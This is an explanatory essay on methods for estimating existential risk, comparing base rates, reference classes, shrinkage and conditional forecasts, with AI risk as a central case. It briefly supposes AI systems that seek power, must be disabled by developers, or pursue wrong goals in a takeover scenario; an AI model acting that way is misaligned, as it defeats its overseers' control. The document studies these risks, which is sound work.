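A forecaster can correct a biased baseline by asking how often similar events have happened before considering arguments about the future. The forecaster picks a reference class, uses the frequency of the event in that class as a starting probability, and adjusts for whatever is different this time. According to Tetlock, the best forecasters typically work this way. But human extinction has a past frequency of zero, and later evidence cannot raise a starting probability of zero.

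### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability p in every period, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. The chance of n periods without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of p then gives the probability that the event happens in the next period:

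$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The same reasoning gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that it happens at least once in the next m periods.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of extinction in the next century, about 0.05%. If the period is a year instead, the chance is 1 in 200,002 for the next year and again about 0.05% for the next hundred. The choice of period makes no difference when the record is this long, but it matters a lot when the record is short. The table gives the chance of extinction in the next 100 years, counting part of a century as a fraction.

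| Record starts with | Length in years | Period is a year | Period is a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| The Industrial Revolution | 250 | 28% | 22% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 55% | 36% |
| A technology that arrives today | 0 | 99% | 50% |

The starting point affects the estimate far more than the unit does. Moving it from the first *Homo sapiens* to the first nuclear weapon raises the estimate about a thousandfold without any new information about the danger.

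Neither starting point is clearly right. The long record consists almost entirely of years in which nobody could have destroyed humanity. The short record leaves out most of the evidence, so the estimate depends mainly on Laplace's initial assumption that extinction has a 50% chance of happening in the first period. That assumption is absurd for most new technologies. If the period is a day, for example, the rule gives a new technology a 50% chance of causing human extinction within a day of its invention.

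### The bound on natural extinction

A long record of survival can rule out high extinction rates without Laplace's opening assumption. Ord used 2,000 centuries of survival to rule out a natural risk of 1% a century, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) do the same for lower rates in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. At 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider the true rate almost certain to be lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten.

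Applying the one-in-ten standard to the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. This bound is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards, but the true rate could be much lower.

The tightest bound, based on the survival of our genus, is the least secure because a genus can survive while species within it die out. Several human species did die out, some probably because of our ancestors. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions a year per million species, or an annual chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. That rate is well within the bounds from the 200,000-year record but slightly above the bound from the genus.

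These bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the period, so they do not apply to new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 0.04% of the history of *Homo sapiens*, and advanced AI for none of it. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that, at those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their loosest bound.

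The bounds constrain estimates of natural dangers that technology makes worse. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must also think that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous.

### Observer selection

Nobody can observe a history in which humanity died out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on historical frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. It gives no confidence to a historical estimate for an event that would be certain to kill everyone.

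Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this effect could distort their bounds by modelling the time a species needs before it can study its own past. If a species can reach that stage early by luck, the distortion is small, and in their simplest model it never doubles a bound. This is because when extinction rates are high, the few species that survive long enough to study their past are mostly the ones that got there quickly, and they would find a history much shorter than 200,000 years.

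The distortion is severe only if reaching that stage early is practically impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) goes further and argues that the historical record needs no correction. To see why, suppose the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each generation is either 10% or 40%, and each eruption has a 50% chance of killing everyone. After ten generations, the survivors find traces of one eruption.

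| Evidence | How strongly it favours 10% over 40% |
|---|---|
| Everyone survived ten generations | 5.6 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that everyone survived | 1.7 to 1 |
| Both together | 9.6 to 1 |

Survivors who take their own existence for granted use only the second row, and conclude that the record provides almost no evidence. Thomas says they should also use the first row, since ten generations were much more likely to survive if eruptions were rare. Using both rows gives the same result as for a coin that lands heads once in ten flips, when nobody's survival depends on the coin.

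Thomas thinks the opposing view rests on a misleading analogy. Someone who fishes with a net with six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But if an expert had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. In the same way, the fact that humans are here to study the past is evidence about how dangerous it was.

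Thomas's argument is persuasive if survivors may count their own existence as evidence, which is the main point in dispute. The dispute has little effect on AI's share of existential risk. Even if Ord's estimate for natural hazards were ten times too low, correcting it would add only about 0.1 percentage points to a total risk of 19%.

### Reference classes for AI risk

AI has no long record of its own, so forecasters have to use past frequencies from other domains. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected dozens of these frequencies and grouped them into reference classes. For each class, the table shows his average estimate of the chance of human extinction in the first fifty years of superhuman AI, with some of his reasons for and against using that class.

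| Reference class | Extinction within 50 years | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a more capable newcomer | 6.7% | Most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence, so they should hold for animals too | Hunting and disease may have no parallel in AI |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | AI most obviously belongs here | Which inventions looked threatening is subjective |
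| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | Data exist for cars, drugs and meat | These defects are unlike an AI with the wrong goals |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | Future AI may resemble present AI | Too few deaths to extrapolate from |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | 0.005% | As with AI, people have argued that these could end humanity | An AI can pursue goals, an asteroid can't |

Freitas-Groff's numbers depend heavily on how he defines each class. About half of all species of large animals died out in the millennia after humans reached them. But he knows of no other great ape that caused an extinction, so he also divides that half by the eight species of great ape, which gives about 6%. Dividing it by all 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

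For inventions, he uses a variant of Laplace's rule, 1/(2n + 2), which initially gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. He gets 5% if he counts broad categories of threatening invention, which corresponds to nine categories, and 0.6% if he counts individual inventions, which corresponds to about eighty. He thinks the rule's results are too high for extinction because they leave out everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

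Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, followed by the other proposed causes of extinction. His overall estimate is about 4% with an ordinary weighted average and 0.03% with a geometric one, which gives low estimates much more influence. The choice of average therefore changes his estimate by a factor of more than a hundred.

Extinction is only part of existential risk, so he also estimates how much of humanity's resources a superhuman AI would control. One of his comparisons is with governments and corporations, which he treats as superhuman intelligences made of many people. Across all the classes, the average is 16–26%, and he expects existential risk to fall between this range and the range for extinction.

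#### The pace inside the classes

These fifty-year figures start from the arrival of superhuman AI, so the risks are conditional on its arrival. But Freitas-Groff summarises them as the probability of extinction by 2070, which makes sense only if such AI arrives almost at once. A forecaster who expects it in 2060 would count only the first ten years, for which the species class gives a risk of 1.6%, compared with 6.7% over the full fifty years.

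He also has to assume how fast an AI would act. The large-animal extinctions he counts took place over some 36,000 years. If a superhuman AI changed the world at the same speed, it would cause practically no extinctions in its first fifty years. He estimates that if its speed instead depended on how much computation it performed, it could get through the equivalent of human history in that time. He gives the two possibilities equal weight. The highest estimate in the table therefore depends partly on a guess about pace.

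### Grilo's estimates for war

Past frequencies can also produce far lower estimates. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo puts the annual probability that a war causes human extinction at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion. He was responding to an essay by Stephen Clare, who had estimated about 1% over 77 years, or 0.0124% a year. Clare also relied on the history of war deaths, but his estimate is about two billion times higher.

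Grilo took combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014, as a fraction of the world's population, and doubled them to allow for civilians. He kept the deadliest tenth of those years and fitted 111 types of probability distribution to them. His preferred estimate is the median of the extinction probabilities from the 100 that fitted best.

In the worst year on record, combatant deaths came to 0.15% of the world's population, so every estimate depends on how a distribution behaves far beyond the data. Clare used a power law, in which the probability of at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), so a war with ten times as many deaths is less likely by the same factor at every scale. Under a generalised Pareto distribution, the probability can fall faster, and there can be an upper limit on deaths.

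| Distribution | Variation in the data explained | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 99.7% | 0.0122% |
| Generalised Pareto | 99.8% | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best fits | 99.7% | 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Many of these distributions fit the data almost equally well. Among the 102 that explain at least 99.7% of the variation, the annual probability of extinction ranges from zero to 15.7%. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, told Grilo that this measure of fit is unreliable for such data, and that the calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo says his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

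He prefers distributions that fall away faster because a power law permits any number of deaths, including more people than exist. That shows the power law must fail somewhere, but not that it fails before reaching extinction. The sample of about twenty years is also smaller than it looks, because twelve of those years belong to just two events, the world wars.

#### Median or mean

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the estimate, objected to the use of a median. If a forecaster doesn't know which of several incompatible distributions is right, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities under each distribution, weighted by how likely that distribution is to be right. Giving the power law a weight of 1% would put the annual risk at at least about 1 in a million, roughly 20 million times Grilo's figure.

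Grilo agrees with this in theory, but thinks that a simple average lets a few extreme models dominate the result. He adds that models with a risk as high as Clare's imply at least a 15% chance of extinction whenever a war kills a tenth of humanity in a year, which he finds far too high. That is a reason to give those models less weight, but to get the total down to his estimate, he would have to give the power law a weight of less than one in a billion. Twenty years of data could not justify that much confidence.

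#### Whether future wars resemble past ones

In a reply to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Clare accepts that his own estimate was too high but thinks Grilo's is much too low. He argues that the Second World War was so deadly partly because globalisation and weapons such as machine guns and bombs had changed how large a war could get, and that later technology has probably changed this again. A frequency calculated over 1816 to 2014 combines wars fought with muskets and wars fought under nuclear threat.

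Grilo responds that better weapons usually come with better protection. Deaths in conflict as a fraction of the world's population show no clear trend since 1400, and the area that a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89% since 1962. These are fair points against assuming that risk rises in step with technology. But they don't show what would happen if a new weapon were developed before any defence against it, because humanity has survived throughout the historical record, which therefore contains no such case on the scale needed to cause extinction.

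Another commenter asked whether the same method, applied to past deaths from cars and factory machines, would show that AI is harmless. Grilo agreed that using it this way would be a mistake, because advanced AI is more like a new species than a car. He also accepted that an annual extinction risk as low as his estimate for war would make no sense for AI.

Grilo's estimates for other hazards are similarly low. He puts the annual extinction risk at about 6 in a trillion for nuclear war, and at 2 to 3 in 100 trillion each for supervolcanoes and for asteroids and comets. The nuclear estimate assumes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world can't produce enough food, and isn't fitted to past wars. Using all these figures in Ord's table without changing its AI estimate would raise AI's share of the total risk only slightly, because nuclear war and natural hazards together contribute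 about 0.1 percentage points.

### When no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there is no suitable reference class for AI risk. They accept that choosing a reference class always involves judgement, but to different degrees. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, and past accidents are good enough for car insurance, where the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to predict this way, and human extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that they think frequencies can't provide a usable probability.

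They argue that extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no help, because none of these is evidence of whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. With asteroids, by contrast, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts that nobody has seen. No comparable theory connects the harm AI has already done to an AI takeover.

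Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using such probabilities to justify costly public policy. They think past breakthroughs and disasters can still offer insights that don't need to be quantified.

Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AI is unprecedented, but argues that several poor reference classes can still narrow the range of reasonable estimates. People often dismiss the method as "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. He thinks both sides still learn which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his data, high estimates of extinction risk depend largely on the comparison with animals that encountered humans.

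A mixture of classes gives the probability

$$P=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_kf_k$$

where each f is the frequency in one class and each w is the weight it deserves, with the weights adding up to 1. Someone who gives the species class a weight of 10%, at Freitas-Groff's 6.7%, can't reach a total below 0.67%, however low the other frequencies are. To defend an estimate of one in a million, they would have to give that class almost no weight, and explain why.

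The mixture therefore makes extremely low estimates hard to defend, but it doesn't settle much else. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that averaging several irrelevant frequencies doesn't produce a relevant one. Even if the classes are relevant, Freitas-Groff's two averages have very different implications for AI's share. Set against Ord's 9 percentage points for all other risks, an AI risk of 0.03% would be 0.3% of the total and an AI risk of 4% would be 31%. (Both understate the share, since they cover only extinction.)

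### Counting years or counting inventions

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the period or cases in the sample. Extrapolating the current trend, which did well in the 2022 tournament, similarly assumes that the future will resemble the recent past. The implications of this assumption for pace depend on what the forecaster counts.

Suppose people made twenty dangerous inventions at a steady pace over the past hundred years and survived them all. The table applies Laplace's rule to the next ten years.

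| Pace over the next ten years | New dangerous inventions | Risk, counting years | Risk, counting inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention stops | 0 | 9% | 0% |
| Same as before | 2 | 9% | 9% |
| A century of invention in a decade | 20 | 9% | 49% |

The percentages are too high to take literally because they reflect Laplace's opening assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on that assumption. A forecaster who counts years assumes that dangerous inventions will keep arriving at the old rate. The estimate will be too low if AI speeds up invention and too high if progress stalls.

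Years are the natural unit for measuring state risks such as nuclear war, at least while arsenals and politics stay roughly the same. Inventions are a better unit for transition risks, although counting them assumes that each new invention is about as dangerous as earlier ones and that people have as much time as before to learn to handle it.

For nearly all of the past 200,000 years, technology hardly changed from one century to the next. A forecaster who applies the record of that whole period to every hazard assumes a pace at which nobody would ever build advanced AI. That would lower AI's share of the estimated risk, but only because the forecaster has assumed that progress is slow. Counting inventions instead of years avoids this, but the forecaster then has to predict how many dangerous inventions are coming, and can't do so from past frequencies if AI changes the rate at which people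 invent things.

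## Correcting the baseline with shrinkage and conditional forecasts

A forecaster who distrusts an existing estimate can correct it without starting again from past frequencies. *Shrinkage* moves an uncertain estimate partway towards a typical value for estimates of its kind. *Conditional forecasting* replaces a single estimate with several, each assuming a different pace of progress, so that people who disagree about the pace can see how much their disagreement affects the estimate.

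### The optimizer's curse

The case for shrinkage rests on a statistical effect that Smith and Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three investments will all return exactly zero, and an analyst's estimate of each return is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three will average about 0.85 points, because the highest estimate is probably too high. With ten such investments, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 points, and with a hundred, about 2.5.

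The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the top-ranked option can still be a good choice, but it's a mistake to expect it to be as good as its estimate. He sees a similar problem in the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse falls as the true values of the options move further apart. If AI is far more dangerous than any other hazard, it will rank first even without errors in the estimates, and its estimate won't overstate the risk by much. Anyone who applies the curse to existential risks therefore needs a view on how widely the true risks differ, which nobody has measured.

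### A model of ranked threats

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulates a researcher who estimates the extinction risk from 100 threats and then ranks them. The true risks start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law, so one-tenth as many threats exceed a risk level ten times as high. Each estimate is the true risk multiplied or divided by a random error factor, which is below 100 about two-thirds of the time. titotal based the size of this error on how widely experts' answers differ in surveys.

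In a typical run, the top-ranked threat seems to have about a 1% chance of wiping out humanity when the true chance is about one in a million. The median overestimate is about 60,000-fold. titotal then varied the assumptions.

| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about a million times |
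| Researcher underestimates every threat 1,000-fold on average | about 10 times |
| More varied true risks and smaller errors | over 100 times |
| 1,000 threats, less varied true risks and larger errors | about a trillion times |

Another version has 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, and 50 "speculative" ones, whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 100. The true risks follow the same distribution in both groups. In the median run, the top speculative threat looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one is really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal concludes that if Ord considers the AI estimate much less certain, he could reasonably rank nuclear war higher after correcting for the curse.

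#### Objections to the model

One commenter replied that the choice of parameters fully explains the result. The true risks in the simulation mostly differ by less than a factor of 100, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude, so the errors were bound to determine the ranking. titotal answered with the fifth version in the table, where the true risks vary more and the overestimate is still large.

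The original settings also almost rule out a high risk from the start. They give each threat a 1 in 100,000 chance of a true risk above 1%, so there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the hundred threats is that dangerous. Someone who thinks AI might pose a 10% risk has no reason to accept that distribution. titotal found that the minimum risk made no difference to the overestimate within the range explored, but a much higher minimum would. If every threat had a true risk of at least 1 in 10,000, no estimate could be more than 10,000 times too high, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

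titotal calls the power law "a little dodgy" and expects any serious mistake to be there. The evidence for it comes mostly from comparing events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, and may not apply to comparisons between asteroids, wars and AI. The model also leaves out errors that affect all the estimates alike, which would probably weaken the curse.

The simulation usually produces a different winner from one run to the next, yet AI, pandemics and nuclear war consistently appear near the top of real lists. In a closely knit field, titotal suggests, an early overestimate of AI risk could have spread from a few founders to everyone else. Another commenter found this implausible because researchers with quite separate backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chinese academics, had come to share the concern. That makes a single inherited error less likely, though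 these people may have read some of the same arguments.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. An estimate that is very uncertain and at the top of a list is probably too high, but the "50,000 times" figure depends mostly on titotal's assumptions about the true risks.

### Shrinking two estimates

Shrinkage corrects for the curse by combining each estimate with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what someone would expect before seeing the estimate. Because existential risk estimates differ by orders of magnitude, it makes sense to work with their base-10 logarithms, so that 10% becomes −1 and 0.1% becomes −3. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves on this scale, the corrected estimate is

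$$\hat{x}=\frac{s^2x+e^2m}{s^2+e^2}$$

x is the original estimate, e is the standard deviation of its error, and m and s are the centre and spread of the prior. A larger e gives the prior more influence.

Take a prior centred on −4, or 1 in 10,000, with a spread of 1. Suppose the estimate for AI is 10% with an error of 1, and the estimate for nuclear war is 0.1% with an error of 0.5. Then

$$\hat{x}_{\text{AI}}=\frac{-1-4}{2}=-2.5,\qquad \hat{x}_{\text{nuclear}}=\frac{-3+0.25\times(-4)}{1.25}=-3.2$$

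The AI estimate falls from 10% to 0.32%, while the nuclear estimate falls only from 0.1% to 0.063%. The ratio between them drops from 100 to about 5. The next table keeps the estimates and their errors the same but changes the prior.

| Centre of the prior | Spread | AI | Nuclear war | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.32% | 0.063% | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3.2% | 0.16% | 20 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.032% | 0.025% | 1.3 |
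| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.040% | 0.032% | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2.5% | 0.087% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 for AI, 1 in 10,000 for nuclear war | 1 | 3.2% | 0.063% | 50 |

With a spread of 1 and a common prior centred below about 1 in 2 million, nuclear war would outrank AI. In the last row, a forecaster decides that AI belongs to a more dangerous class of hazard and gives it a separate prior. This restores half the original ratio, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about either hazard.

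These corrected estimates are medians, but the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean of the risks the forecaster still considers possible after shrinkage. The means are about 1.2% for AI and 0.11% for nuclear war, a ratio of 11. The AI mean is further above its median than the nuclear mean is because the AI estimate remains more uncertain.

#### Where the prior comes from

In other fields, analysts can base the prior on results. titotal gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which cut its estimate of the benefits of deworming by a factor of about 8 because the estimate relied heavily on one trial. Later trials could show whether the cut was too large or too small, but nobody can check a prior for extinction risk this way.

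Beard and colleagues point out that the choice of starting probability hardly matters in most of science, because later evidence outweighs it, but matters a great deal for existential risk, where evidence is sparse. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections like this one are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly, and that it is a mistake to express every kind of uncertainty as a precise probability.

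#### What shrinkage does to the pace assumption

Shrinkage lowers a high estimate without showing which part of it was wrong. Lowering Ord's AI estimate from 10% to 0.32% by changing the pace alone would require cutting his 50% chance of arrival this century to 1.6%, which almost no forecaster believes. If the 50% is right, the risk conditional on arrival has to fall from 20% to about 0.6%. A correction this large is therefore mostly a claim about conditional risk.

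Shrinkage can also make an existing bias worse. With the first prior in the table and an error of 1, it would cut the tournament superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI from 0.38% to 0.06%, even though better forecasts of pace would presumably have raised it.

The optimizer's curse can affect pace estimates too. If people compare dozens of technologies and worry about the one that seems to be advancing fastest, its apparent speed is probably partly luck. Measurements made after the selection are less prone to this bias because they didn't influence which technology was chosen.

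### A separate forecast for each pace

Conditional forecasting deals with pace directly. The forecaster describes several possible rates of progress, estimates every hazard under each one, and then weights the results by how likely each rate is:

$$R_h=\sum_s w_s\,r_{h,s}$$

where r is the risk from hazard h in scenario s, and w is the probability of that scenario. Estimating *every* hazard this way matters because faster progress in AI would probably also change the risks from pandemics and new weapons.

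Here is an invented example, with existential risks up to 2100.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast | Weighted 60/30/10 | Weighted 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| All other hazards | 2% | 2.5% | 4% | 2.35% | 3.0% |
| AI's share | 20% | 55% | 71% | 48% | 64% |

The forecaster who considers slow progress most likely rates the risk from AI slightly below that from the other hazards combined, while the one who expects faster progress rates it well above. They agree about every risk in every scenario, so their different expectations about pace are enough to reverse the ranking. If the middle scenario keeps its weight of 30%, AI moves ahead once the chance of fast progress exceeds just 12%.

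A forecaster who increased the AI estimate to 5.3% but forgot to adjust the others would put AI's share at 69% instead of 64%. Another easy mistake is to average the shares across scenarios. Under the first set of weights, the weighted average of 20%, 55% and 71% is about 36%, but the correct share is 48%, because total risk is much higher in the fast scenario than in the slow one.

The same arithmetic can reveal an unstated assumption about pace. If someone puts the overall AI risk at 3%, but says it would be 1% with slow progress and 10% with fast progress, those estimates are consistent only if fast progress has a probability of about 22%. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people who do this with the slow and fast scenarios can see whether they disagree about how likely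 each scenario is or about the risk within each.

The method depends on forecasters giving sensible answers about worlds they don't expect, and on "fast" referring only to the pace of progress, without other assumptions such as reckless competition.

### Learning from errors about pace

Suppose the forecaster with the 60/30/10 weights learns that AI passed a difficult test years earlier than most people expected. The forecaster then adjusts each scenario's weight according to how likely that scenario made the result.

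| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of the result in this scenario | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Weight × chance | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| New weight | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Dividing each product by their total, 15%, gives the new weights. These match the second set of weights in the earlier example, so this single surprise raises the AI estimate from 2.2% to 5.3%.

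A record of past errors can update the weights in the same way, but the errors have to be about the technology being forecast. The 2022 tournament's record supports more weight on fast progress in AI but less on fast progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so the forecaster may need separate scenarios for different fields.

Several surprises with the same cause should also count for less than the same number of independent ones. The result in the table multiplies the odds of fast over slow progress by 12. Four independent results of that kind would multiply the odds by about 20,000, but four that all reflect one unexpected improvement in language models are hardly stronger evidence than a single result.

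The surprise gives no information about the *risk within* each scenario. A second forecaster might use the same weights but think every AI risk is a hundred times lower, so that fast progress brings a risk of 0.1% instead of 10%. Both gave the test result the same probability, so both change the weights in the same way. The first forecaster's overall risk estimate rises from 2.2% to 5.3% and the second's from 0.022% to 0.053%, so the estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred.

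Updating the conditional risk requires an observation that is more likely under one view of the danger than the other, such as evidence about whether developers can keep increasingly capable systems under control. That kind of evidence is harder to get. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute leave open how far people should trust either side of their 2023 project on the risk by 2100 if that side turns out to be right about AI in 2030.

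### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for identifying what to watch for when updating an estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events on the way to a final outcome, here human extinction caused by AI by 2100. For each event, the forecaster estimates how likely it is and how much it would raise or lower the probability of the outcome.

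McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters and asked them for plausible events that would greatly change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which measures how much learning the answer is expected to change the forecast. A question scores low if its event would change the forecast enormously but almost certainly won't happen.

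They compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The table shows some of the scores as percentages of the information that a complete answer about extinction would provide.

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
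| Will AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or assets? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue will deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will extinction-level pathogens be feasible? | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Will work on controlling superintelligent AI succeed? | Websites | 0.28% |
| Will machines match human intelligence? | Websites | 0.14% |

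The question about matching human intelligence is most directly about pace, and it scored lowest in the table. Questions about the acceleration of AI made up 48% of the website set but only 36% of the interview set, while questions about harm made up 7% of the website set and 20% of the interview set. Public forecasting has thus focused more on pace than people's own reasons for worrying would suggest. Pace is still relevant, though. The revenue question came third, and a fast-growing AI industry would presumably attract more investment in research.

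The scores come from only eight people, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk and spent no more than a minute on some of their forecasts. They measure how much these forecasters expected to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether they would. The experts, by contrast, were unusually worried about AI risk. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction at more than 10%, and those who expected faster progress generally seemed to expect more danger.

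Combining the branches of a tree can also be misleading. If AI had already caused large-scale deaths, a finding that AI systems seek power would probably be less surprising, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the effects of the two events. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the same problem in its 2023 project, where it didn't know how strongly the answers to different questions were linked.

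The trees have these limits, but unlike scenario weights, they show which observations would change the conditional risk as well as the pace. Forecasters can now answer four of the most informative questions on the public website Metaculus, in its *Conditional Trees* series (2024).

### Scenarios for 2030

Governments tend to prefer scenarios without probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four such scenarios.

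| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at intellectual work |

The researchers interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios but thought a much wider range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios, and declined to say how likely each was.

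The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. It uses the OECD's four scenarios, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. The report and the OECD paper are not independent support for that range of scenarios. Bengio, who chaired the report, was one of the OECD's nine experts, and the OECD paper thanks the report's writing team for its input.

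Scenarios like these help counter the habit of planning for one expected pace and ignoring the rest, a bias that neither shrinkage nor a single forecast addresses. But they go out of date quickly. The OECD paper used information up to October 2025 and appeared in February 2026. By then, METR had measured the best model's time horizon on software tasks at 12 hours. By that measure, AI was already between the first two scenarios for 2030, although METR requires only a 50% success rate.

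The scenarios also stop at 2030, while most of the risk estimates run to 2100. Some of the experts expected slow progress until 2030 but still thought AI would reach the abilities in the "accelerates" scenario in later decades, so matching "progress slows" with a low risk for the whole century would misread their views. The fast scenario also can't continue for long, because it assumes that the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling and that each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes seven months, the formula reaches infinitely long tasks in under six years.

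#### When fast also means unsafe

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does more to separate pace from danger. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios. Security measures contain most harms in one of these and struggle to contain many of them in the other. Progress continues at its present rate in two more scenarios. It takes off in only one, where developers neglect safety and AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. A reader who used these scenarios to estimate how risk depends on pace would find fast progress extremely dangerous, partly because no scenario combines fast progress with careful development.

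The office's experts chose the original five scenarios from 13 because they were diverse and informative, not because they were likely. Weighting them equally would put the chance of a take-off at 20% only because one of the five includes a take-off. Weighting the OECD's four scenarios equally would give 25%.

Like the OECD, the Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing whether a policy would work in very different futures, but comparing AI with other hazards requires more. Beard and colleagues want researchers to combine such scenarios into a single assessment, which requires a weight for each scenario and an estimate of the risk from every hazard within it.

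### What each method can correct

| Method | Bias it can remove | Bias it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | Forgetting how rarely similar events have happened | Assuming that the future will be as slow as the past |
| Shrinkage | Overestimating whichever uncertain hazard comes top | Underestimating a hazard that really is exceptional |
| Weighted conditional forecasts | Hiding the pace assumption, or using different ones for different hazards | Treating guesses about unfamiliar worlds as precise |
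| Conditional trees | Watching popular questions that would change few minds | Adopting the interviewees' ideas of how a catastrophe would happen |
| Scenarios without probabilities | Planning for only one pace | Giving vivid or convenient scenarios too much weight |

Only weighted conditional forecasts can correct a baseline biased towards fast or slow progress without also changing the conditional risks. Shrinkage doesn't distinguish between the two biases. Past frequencies do affect the pace assumption, but they usually make it slower, whether or not it was too fast.

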